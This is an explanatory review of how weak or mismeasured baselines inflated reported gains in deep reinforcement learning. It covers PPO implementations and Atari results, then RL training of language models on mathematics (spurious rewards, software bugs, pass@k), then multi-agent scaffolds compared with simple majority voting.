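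Adding the same details to every algorithm doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that one of PPO's nine details, a limit on how fast its reward predictions change, made performance worse. Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice*, ran ten seeds on six control tasks and found that rescaling the measurements helped TRPO considerably but hurt TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. PPO needed two extra features to learn anything on some tasks. A baseline therefore needs the details that suit it, which may differ from those that suit the new method.

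In another case, the code contradicted the published explanation. TRPO and similar algorithms learn from how much reward follows each action. This signal is noisy, so they subtract an estimate of the reward expected in the current situation. (Researchers also call this estimate a baseline, but it is unrelated to the baselines used to compare methods.) Several papers made the estimate also depend on the action, and reported less noise and faster learning.

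*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) splits the noise into three parts: variation in the situations the agent visits, the actions it picks, and what happens afterwards. The new estimates can reduce only the second part. In the tasks that Tucker and colleagues measured, either that part was already small or the learned estimates reduced it no more than ordinary ones did.

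They then read the code behind the reported gains. One method, Q-Prop, adds a correction so that the average update stays accurate. Its code rescaled the main term but not the correction, which made the updates less noisy but systematically wrong. Q-Prop beat TRPO on HalfCheetah and Humanoid with this error, but did no better than TRPO over ten seeds once it was fixed, so the higher scores came from the error. In a second program, the new estimate appeared to reduce noise by a factor of up to a million, mainly because the network that predicts rewards had trained too little. An ordinary estimate gave a similar reduction.

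### Older algorithms with more practice per game

People can learn an Atari game in minutes, while standard algorithms needed days of play. *Atari 100k*, a benchmark of 26 games, therefore limits agents to 100,000 interactions per game, or about two hours of play. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced SimPLe, which learns a simulator of each game and practises inside it. SimPLe learned faster than the algorithms PPO and Rainbow on nearly all the games, and more than ten times faster on a few. Rainbow, a strong older algorithm, has no simulator and learns repeatedly from stored past moves.

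van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, found this result surprising. For situations that the agent has already met, a memory is as good as a perfect simulator, so practice with an imperfect one that starts from those same situations shouldn't teach more. But SimPLe got far more practice. Rainbow's usual settings come from experiments with 50 million interactions and update its network only once every four. Van Hasselt and colleagues updated it after every interaction, started learning earlier and made each update look further ahead. Rainbow then matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions, led by about 25% after 100,000, and won 17 of the 26 games. It learned from 3.2 million remembered moves, against 15.2 million simulated ones for SimPLe.

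Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, made a similar change, with eight updates per interaction, and found that Rainbow and SimPLe each won 13 games. SimPLe's largest published advantage had been on Freeway, where it scored 16.7 and the original Rainbow baseline scored 0.1. Kielak's Rainbow scored 25. Kielak's version finished training within a day on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. SimPLe still led by a wide margin on some games, scoring 12.8 to Rainbow's 1.3 on Pong and about three times Rainbow's score on Crazy Climber. Its overall gain vanished, but a learned simulator may still help with certain games.

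Kielak applied the same idea to Episodic Backward Update, which had beaten DQN, Rainbow's predecessor, on 20 of 25 games. When DQN updated its network after every interaction, Episodic Backward Update beat it on only 14 of the 25. A method no better than DQN would win at least 14 games by chance about a third of the time.

Later work used these two re-tests as baselines, but the ranking of their agents proved uncertain. Published median scores put Kielak's Rainbow ahead of van Hasselt and colleagues' version. Agarwal and colleagues re-analysed the benchmark by drawing many small sets of runs from a larger pool, and found that van Hasselt and colleagues' version might be better. They estimated that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs on all 26 games, more than most research groups can manage. Some later studies report interquartile means instead, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents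 are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests Atari agents on modified games.

Older algorithms also caught up in cooperative games. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) found that ordinary PPO, with little tuning, often matched or beat specialised methods on four sets of games, including StarCraft battles and the card game Hanabi. One of those methods was QMIX, which trains a team by combining its members' separate estimates of how good their actions are. QMIX's own successors had also been compared against a weak version of it. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gave QMIX and its later variants the same code-level improvements and found that the original outperformed the variants in StarCraft.

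### Five versions of PPO

By 2025, researchers could download these algorithms from well-known software libraries, but different versions of the same algorithm did not always perform equally well. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested five versions of PPO with the same settings on 56 Atari games, training five agents per game with each. Half of the agents trained with three of the versions scored better than a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of those trained with the other two. A researcher who used one of the two weaker versions as a baseline could therefore have reported a large improvement without improving the algorithm.

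The three better versions were about equal overall but differed significantly on nine games. With 56 tests at the 5% level, about three such differences should appear by chance, and four of the nine remain significant after Holm's correction. Hundal and colleagues traced some of the differences to the maximum length of a game. One version let games run longer than the others and scored 2.1 million on Atlantis. With the usual limit, it scored 850,000, similar to the others.

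They also repeated an earlier study of DDPG's settings on HalfCheetah, using another library's version of the algorithm. Two of the study's three conclusions changed. The network size and reward scale that had each looked best were now level with at least one alternative. Five agents per setting may be too few to reveal a modest difference, so these results weaken the original advice but don't refute it. Hundal and colleagues identified 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that treated different versions of an algorithm as interchangeable, including 16 from two leading conferences in 2023. They didn't re-run those papers' comparisons, so it is unclear how many of the conclusions would change.

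### Gains that survived

In drone racing, deep reinforcement learning was tested against a much stronger baseline. The standard engineering approach, optimal control, uses the equations of flight to plan a fast path and then steers the drone along it. In *Reaching the limit in autonomous racing* (2023), Song, Romero and colleagues compared it with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, and the network flew faster. Some of the team had helped develop the optimal-control methods, so they had the expertise to run them well.

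The study attributed the network's advantage to a better goal rather than better optimisation of a given goal. Optimal control has to follow a planned path, and when the air or the motors behave unexpectedly, returning to that path may not be the quickest way through the next gate. The network learned directly from progress through the course, and training on many slightly different simulated drones prepared it for unexpected conditions. On a real drone, the network reached 108 kilometres per hour and accelerations above 12 g.

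The gains in board games also held up. Hundal and colleagues recount that AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that combines a neural network with search, beat champion programs at chess, shogi and Go. Programmers had spent decades refining the best chess programs, so the baseline was strong.

Linear policies did very well at simulated walking but would fail at Go. A linear policy scores each possible move by adding up a fixed contribution from every point on the board, but the importance of a stone depends on the stones around it. For example, a move that saves a group is valuable only if the group can still live, which can depend on a single stone elsewhere. Fixed contributions can't express most such combinations.

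Images cause a similar difficulty. In the walking tasks, the simulator provides joint angles and speeds, so the agent doesn't have to infer them from images. On an Atari screen, a linear policy gives each pixel a fixed weight, even though the same bright pixel could be part of an enemy, a bullet or the score. The linear policy is more of an obstacle than the random search, since Evolution Strategies learned to play many Atari games by randomly perturbing neural networks, though it needed hundreds of processors to do so quickly.

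## Do reinforcement learning gains in language models survive a correctly measured starting model?

Developers now use PPO and its descendants to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The language model is the policy. It observes the text so far and its action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. One round of training with GRPO, a common variant of PPO, works like this:

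1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, often eight.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the network so that solutions with a positive result become more likely and the others less likely.

If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

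The obvious baseline is the same model before reinforcement learning. It needs no extra training, but its score depends on the prompt, the sampling temperature, the length limit and the program that extracts the answer from the text. A second baseline is the standard recipe of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning.

### Gains within the starting model's own spread

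Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small models with 20 seeds each on three mathematics tests. The seeds affected only how the finished models answered, yet scores on the smaller tests varied by 5 to 15 points. They then re-tested published models under uniform conditions, with ten seeds for the smallest tests and the best sampling settings for each model. Seven of those models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was trained to imitate the solutions of DeepSeek's much larger R1. The table gives the percentage of problems each one solved.

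| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 75.0 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 73.0 | 84.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 69.2 | 84.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 72.5 | 86.6 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 79.5 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 78.8 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 |

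The starting model's score on AIME 2024 varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The three Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, scored well within that distance of the starting model. STILL-3 led by 6 points on AIME 2024, which is harder to dismiss as seed noise, but it gained less than 2 points on every other test, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement overall. II-Thought and FastCuRL improved modestly, mostly on the older tests. Only DeepScaleR's gain, which included 8 points on AIME 2025, clearly survived.

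Reinforcement learning did more for models that had not already learned from R1. Three recipes raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of Alibaba's open models, from 64.3% on MATH500 to between 76.5% and 79.4%, but Alibaba's own tuned version scored 82.9%. On AIME 2025, the three trained models scored 7.8% to 10.7%, compared with 8.7% before training. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, did better, rising from 0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025 and beating Alibaba's tuned version on five of six tests.

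### Starting scores that were too low

In 2025, several popular papers reported large gains from very weak training signals. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) reported that training a smaller model on a single problem raised its score from 36.0% to 73.6%.

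Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores reported in these two papers and five others against Alibaba's published figures and Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-test, which Prabhu co-wrote. Most of the papers substantially understated the starting score. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the correctly measured starting model.

The next table applies the same check to MATH500 results from the two papers and from a later one, *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The re-measured starting scores come from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

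| Training | Starting model | Reported start | Re-measured start | After training | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards (Shao) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49 | 64.3 | 70 | 6 |
| Correct rewards (Shao) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49 | 64.3 | 78 | 14 |
| One problem (Wang) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 21.9 |
| Random rewards (Wu) | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 64.6 | 57.5 | −7.1 |
| Correct rewards (Wu) | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 64.6 | 71.0 | 6.4 |

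The last column is only a rough guide, because it subtracts scores from different test set-ups. Chandak and colleagues didn't re-run the trained models, and a better set-up might have raised those models' scores too. It would probably have helped the starting models more, since the trained models had already learned to answer in the expected format. Wang and colleagues' model marked a final answer in the required way in only 60% of its MATH500 responses before training, and in almost all of them afterwards.

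Wang and colleagues ran two controls that avoid the problem because every score comes from one set-up. In one, they rewarded the model for any answer in a readable format, right or wrong. On the same 1,209 problems, this raised the score from 36.0% to 65.0%, which is 77% of the gain from rewarding correct answers, which raised it to 73.6%. A second language model judged the untrained model's responses without regard to format and gave them almost the same score, 35.8%, so the scoring program had not simply been overlooking correct answers. Learning to finish with a clear answer seems to have changed how the model worked through the problems.

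In the other control, the team put one solved problem in the prompt and did no training. The smaller model reached 59.0%, compared with 72.8% after training on that problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after training, so the prompt recovered 87% of the gain. However, this control still depended on training, because the team had picked the example using records from an earlier training run. With a standard example from Alibaba, the smaller model scored 34.6%, slightly below its score with no example.

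*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that a meaningless prompt of Latin placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Alibaba's default prompt, before any reinforcement learning. The model gained only slightly more from training with random rewards.

### When weak training signals work

Random rewards can improve a model, which is strange because their effects should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the clipping in PPO's formula, which GRPO shares. With the usual 20% limit, a token with a probability of 90% can fall to 72% before the limit stops it. But it can't rise by 20%, since that would take it above 100%, so the limit never stops its increases. Habits that were already common therefore become more common. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code that it doesn't run,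 and random or otherwise uninformative rewards raised the frequency of this habit from 65% to over 90%. In Qwen models, the habit is associated with better answers. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, often gained nothing from such rewards.

A competing explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025. A third group of researchers argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that the gains depend on how strong the model already is.

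Wu and colleagues tested that third idea by training a Qwen model and a Llama model with different rewards on mathematics and logic puzzles. Some of their results are below, in percentages. Operation is a set of puzzles designed to require little prior knowledge, and SynLogic contains 35 types of logic puzzle.

| Training | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, SynLogic |
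|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Correct rewards | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| Format rewards | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 0.8 |
| Rewards for agreeing with the model's own majority answer | 69.4 | 56.4 | 2.8 | 37.7 | 1.5 |
| Correct rewards on one problem | 65.2 | 69.2 | 0.8 | 30.3 | 0.8 |

Weak signals worked mostly where the model could already find correct answers given several tries. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards also helped on Operation, and neither model could reproduce any of those puzzles from part of the text. Qwen's low starting score makes its MATH500 gains weaker evidence, as the previous table shows. It matters much less for SynLogic, where format rewards left Qwen at 1.5% and correct rewards took it to 42.6%. Formatting can't account for that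 gain, so it is some of the best evidence in these audits that ordinary reinforcement learning with correct rewards improves the model.

The exact cause of the random-reward effect is still unsettled. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training on strings of random tokens in place of problems. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. This suggests that the instruction draws out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

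### A bug in the standard recipe

The standard recipe trains a model first on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and then on its own attempts (reinforcement learning). Newer "mixed-policy" methods do both at once, and several papers reported that they beat the standard recipe. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the apparent advantage to two bugs in widely used training software.

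The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a program for training large models. To save memory, DeepSpeed splits each batch of examples into micro-batches, computes adjustments to the model from each one, and applies their sum. In one memory-saving mode, it applied only the adjustments from the first micro-batch. With eight micro-batches, for instance, it would have discarded seven eighths of the data at every step without an error message. The bug entered the code in September 2024.

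The second bug gave tokens in short solutions more weight than tokens in long ones. The software should have averaged the error over all the tokens in a batch, but it averaged within each mini-batch and then averaged the results. If one mini-batch has 100 tokens with an average error of 2 and another has 900 with an average error of 1, the correct figure is 1.1, but the software would calculate 1.5.

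Limozin and colleagues fixed the two bugs separately and together. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3% on six tests with both bugs present, 49.1% with only the weighting bug fixed, 53.4% with only the DeepSpeed bug fixed, and 54.0% with both fixed. A separate program with neither bug gave 53.8%. The mixed-policy methods ran on software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the baseline.

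They then compared the repaired recipe with five mixed-policy methods:

- **LUFFY** adds expert solutions to the model's own attempts.
- **ReLIFT** alternates between the two kinds of training and uses expert solutions for problems the model can't solve.
- **SRFT** combines both kinds of training in every batch.
- **Prefix-RFT** gives the model the beginning of an expert solution to continue.
- **HPT** switches to imitation whenever all of the model's attempts fail.

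The scores are averages over six mathematics tests for Qwen and five for Llama.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired supervised fine-tuning | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 15.6 |

The reported gain reversed for all five methods. The difference was largest for Llama, which started with less mathematical knowledge. A model that solves almost no problems receives almost no reward, and training it to imitate experts first raises it above that level. A version with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning still averaged 55.6% on Qwen while using about half as much computation as LUFFY, so extra computation doesn't explain the result.

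SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason, which was that its developers had fine-tuned it with a learning rate a tenth of the one other teams used. Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline at 48.3%, and better settings raised it to 53.8%, cutting SRFT's lead over fine-tuning alone from 7.6 points to 2.1. SRFT also kept a lead outside mathematics, averaging 62.5% on three tests of science and general knowledge against 59.9% for the repaired recipe.

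The comparison has some gaps. Limozin and colleagues re-ran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the other methods' scores from their papers. Their LUFFY run on Qwen averaged 46.3%, below the published 50.1% in the table, so the re-run may have put LUFFY at a disadvantage. They couldn't confirm the software settings used for the baselines in the ReLIFT and HPT papers. None of the papers had tried a mixed-policy stage on a model that had already been properly fine-tuned, and it might help there too.

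### Giving the untrained model many tries

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used repeated sampling as the baseline for comparing starting models with the same models after reinforcement learning. They gave each model up to hundreds of tries at a problem and counted it as solved if any try was correct (pass@k, for k tries). The trained models did better with one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the starting models caught up and overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained counterpart after 128 tries.

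Training can raise a model's score when it gets one try per problem but lower its score when it gets many. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 10% chance per try of solving each problem in one half of a test and a 2% chance in the other half. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. With one try per problem, the average score rises from 6% to 45%. With 100 tries, the untrained model solves about 93% of the problems at least once, and the trained model solves 50%.

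A model given many tries is also more likely to reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, which is too small a sample to support a conclusion about difficult problems. The programming results are more convincing, because code rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

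Training that makes a rare success routine is still valuable. Someone who asks a mathematics question usually has no checker to pick out the one correct answer among hundreds, and 128 tries take roughly 128 times as much computation as one. Giving the starting model many tries tests a different claim, that training taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, DeepScaleR led its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one try and 0.2 with ten, so most of its gain there was in reliability. On AIME 2025, about half of its 4.4-point lead remained with ten tries.

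Later work has shown that training can increase the number of problems a model solves when given many tries. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the limit of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, then applies reinforcement learning. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models scored higher with both one try and 256 tries. This only partly answers Yue and colleagues, who had already found that imitating a stronger model raises scores at every number of tries. The teacher may therefore have supplied the new abilities, and reinforcement learning may have made them reliable.

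### Training at the leading laboratories

These audits cover open models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly under 10 billion, and academic training recipes that often run for only a few hundred steps on mathematics problems. The leading laboratories train much larger models. According to Limozin and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 first showed that reinforcement learning could produce long chains of reasoning that solve competition problems, and DeepSeek and the developers of Kimi then published their own recipes. Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would eventually take a model past its starting model, and suggested that practice over many steps in an interactive environment might.

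R1 provides some indirect evidence that large-scale training achieves more. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 39.0% on AIME 2025 after being trained to imitate R1's solutions, while the best of the three small reinforcement learning recipes for the same model reached 10.7%. But R1 is a far larger model, and some of what Qwen learned from its solutions may have come from R1's earlier training. Separating the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the starting model would require testing the large model equally carefully before and after reinforcement learning. Outsiders can rarely do this for commercial systems because companies usually give access only to the finished model.

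## Do elaborate agent designs beat asking the same model several times?

Yue and colleagues used repeated sampling to find out what training adds to a model. The same method can test what a scaffold adds, since many scaffolds call the model dozens of times per task to plan, criticise its own drafts or debate with copies of itself.

### Retrying on short programming problems

In April 2024, the Princeton team behind *AI Agents That Matter* tested scaffolds against repeated sampling on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem came with a few example tests that an agent could run, and a separate set of tests decided the score. The team re-ran three published agents. LDB steps through a failing program to find the bug, LATS explores a tree of alternative programs, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again. The three baselines were much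 simpler:

- **Retry:** call the same model up to five times, stopping when a program passes the example tests.
- **Warming:** do the same, but raise the temperature from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5, so that later tries differ more.
- **Escalation:** start with a small, cheap model and move to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

The table gives the average accuracy over five runs and the average cost of one run through all 164 problems.

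| Agent | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one try | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| GPT-3.5, one try | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| LDB, GPT-3.5 | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| LATS, GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | $9.49 |

Warming matched the best agent's score at less than half the cost. LATS and Reflexion scored lower than a single plain call to GPT-4, and LATS cost 55 times as much as warming. The results were similar with older versions of the models, which were less likely to have seen the problems in training.

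With GPT-3.5, LDB and LATS did beat a single attempt, by more than 6 points. The team didn't test retries with GPT-3.5 alone, so debugging may have helped the weaker model more than extra attempts would have. Escalation scored higher than either at less than half of LDB's cost, but it could switch to GPT-4.

HumanEval also left little room for a better agent to stand out. GPT-4 solved nine tenths of the problems in a single try, and the best score in the table was only about six problems higher. The Princeton team therefore left open whether planning and reflection help on harder programming tasks. According to the project page for *AI Agents That Matter*, a developer of each of the three agents commented on a draft, and the settings for LATS came from its developers.

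### Automatically designed teams against a five-sample vote

In a multi-agent system, several model calls with different roles or instructions exchange messages. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six frameworks that design these systems automatically. DyLAN picks the most useful agents from a pool of roles and has them exchange messages for up to three rounds. MAS-Zero designs new systems for every question and uses a verifier to choose among their answers. ADAS and AFlow use validation questions to search for a good design beforehand. MaAS and MAS-Orchestra train a controller that decides which agents to use for each question.

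The baseline called the same model five times and took a majority vote. The four benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), HLE-Maths (very hard mathematics), SWE-Bench Lite (bugs in real software) and BrowseComp-Plus (questions that require searching a large set of documents). The next table shows accuracy and total cost with GPT-5, the strongest of the four models on most of these tests.

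| Method | GPQA-Diamond | HLE-Maths | SWE-Bench Lite | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 87.1% ($7) | 29.9% ($34) | 43.9% ($15) | 83.3% ($13) |
| Vote of five | 87.4% ($46) | 33.9% ($116) | 57.1% ($286) | 83.9% ($67) |
| DyLAN | 82.3% ($38) | 35.5% ($115) | 56.0% ($227) | 76.2% ($46) |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8% ($637) | 38.2% ($1,288) | 45.5% ($998) | 71.6% ($1,370) |
| AFlow | 84.1% ($275) | 32.7% ($785) | 39.1% ($998) | 75.8% ($190) |
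| MaAS | 87.0% ($39) | 35.3% ($221) | 32.7% ($95) | 81.6% ($126) |
| ADAS | 85.2% ($832) | 34.6% ($847) | 27.2% ($125) | 67.6% ($650) |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5% ($42) | 37.6% ($147) | 41.8% ($84) | 77.9% ($87) |

The vote came first on every benchmark except HLE-Maths. With GPT-4o, an older model, it came first on all four. Jwalapuram and colleagues summarise the frameworks as up to ten times as expensive, but in the table DyLAN cost slightly less than the vote on every benchmark, while MAS-Zero cost 20 times as much on BrowseComp-Plus. The figures for ADAS and AFlow include the one-off cost of searching for a design, which would add much less per question over a million questions than in a test of fewer than 300.

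Several choices favoured the vote. Its reported score is the best the team observed in several sets of runs, which probably adds a point or so. The team ran the frameworks with their default settings and, to save money, cut ADAS's search with GPT-5 from 30 rounds to between 5 and 15 on most benchmarks. These choices could explain the vote's 0.4-point lead over MaAS on GPQA-Diamond. They are less likely to explain the results on SWE-Bench Lite, where five of the six frameworks trailed the vote by 12 to 30 points and four did worse than a single call. The team also had little reason to make the frameworks look bad, since three of its members had helped develop both MAS-Zero and MAS-Orchestra.

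Elaborate designs still beat the vote on hard mathematics when the models were strong. With GPT-5, five of the six frameworks did so on HLE-Maths. MAS-Zero led by 4.3 points but cost 11 times as much as the vote, and the test didn't include a vote with 11 times as many samples. MAS-Orchestra's lead of 3.7 points is more persuasive because it cost only 27% more, though the lead amounts to about six of the 168 problems. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best framework scored 34.5% and the vote 26.2%, each in a single run. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a model must be fairly capable to benefit from a complicated design. GPT-4o solved under 5% of these problems with every method they tried.

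There were smaller exceptions on GPQA-Diamond, where DyLAN beat the vote by about 4 points with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, at a lower cost. But it lost by 5 points with GPT-5, so the two wins may be luck.

The team found that the agents collaborated much less than the frameworks' designs suggest. DyLAN's agents agreed immediately on about 70% of questions with GPT-4o and more than 90% with GPT-5. Giving every agent the same generic role (54.4%) worked about as well as giving them specialist roles (53.4%). Half of AFlow's 14 final designs ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is nearly the same as the baseline. MAS-Zero's verifier selected fewer than 15% of its answers from the later design rounds, which account for much of the cost.

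### A team designed by hand

Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a task that should suit a team of agents. Each of its 588 problems contains a long list of share prices and the trades of two to six investors, and the solver must find which investor could first (or last) have reached a certain profit. The work for each investor is separate, so agents can do it in parallel without reading irrelevant data.

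The researchers then designed a team for this task themselves. One agent works out what the question asks, a second finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third calculates the profits. Ordinary Python code assigns the work and compares the results. With GPT-5, this team solved 96.5% of the problems for $555, while the vote solved 57.0% for $478. With GPT-OSS-120B, the team solved 36.1% against the vote's 26.1%, for about a third of the cost. With GPT-4o, it made almost no difference, because the model kept making retrieval and arithmetic errors.

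Two of the automatic frameworks also beat the vote here with GPT-5, by 4 and 6 points, but neither came close to the hand-designed team. That team had an advantage because its designers knew how to solve the problems and wrote the procedure into its structure. The experiment didn't include a single agent with the same procedure and code, so it doesn't show how much of the 39-point gain came from using several agents. The gain does show that the five-sample vote was far from the best GPT-5 could do.

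### When messages between agents help

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-read the tables of nine studies of multi-agent systems, including the one by Jwalapuram and colleagues. In 123 comparisons, the multi-agent system had beaten a single call and the study also reported a baseline that sampled the same model several times. In 53 of these comparisons (43%), the gain vanished against that stronger baseline. Most of those 53 gains could have been due to chance even against a single call. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the share in the wider literature could be quite different.

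In one of the nine studies, a single call averaged 67.0% over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, and a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%. A vote on the answers the five agents gave before the debate averaged 74.7%. The debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single call, but it lowered the score by 3.2 points compared with voting on the agents' initial answers.

Debates also use more computing than the number of agents suggests. Suppose K agents answer a question over T rounds, and from the second round on each reads the other agents' latest answers. If r is the answer's share of the tokens in an ordinary call, the debate uses as many tokens as

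KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent samples. With five agents, three rounds, and answers as long as the question, that comes to 15 + 40 × 0.5 = 35 samples. A five-sample vote would be a cheap opponent for such a debate, and a debate that loses to it has no excuse of a small budget.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a simple model to explain why discussion between agents can lower accuracy. In each round, a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability b. If these probabilities stay constant, average accuracy moves towards a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, this limit is 60%. A group that starts at 40% accuracy rises to 50% after one round, while a group that starts at 75% falls to 67.5%.

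In an experiment with a small Llama model on 250 exam questions, debate scored 56.7% and a vote of 16 samples scored 58.1% with 29% fewer tokens, though the difference in accuracy is well within chance. But the debating agents all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Users can treat disagreement among independent answers as a sign that the majority may be wrong, and debate removed much of that disagreement.

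If every agent reads the same prompt, their messages can't give any of them new evidence. Messages are more likely to help when agents hold different evidence, when an outside checker can confirm a correction, or when the agents are different models that make different mistakes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested the first condition by giving each of five agents part of the evidence about four candidates. Debate picked the right candidate 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used almost as many tokens. Both scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, while a single call that saw all the evidence scored 92.5%.

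Results from other studies depend on what the researchers held equal. Tran and Kiela (*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, 2026) gave one agent and five multi-agent designs the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent generally matched or beat the teams, unless its ability to use a long context was degraded enough. In the 96 comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi took from the study, the teams trailed by only 0.7 points on average and led in 32. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that agents correcting their own work separately did best overall, and that one long attempt did about as well as debate or better, for less money.

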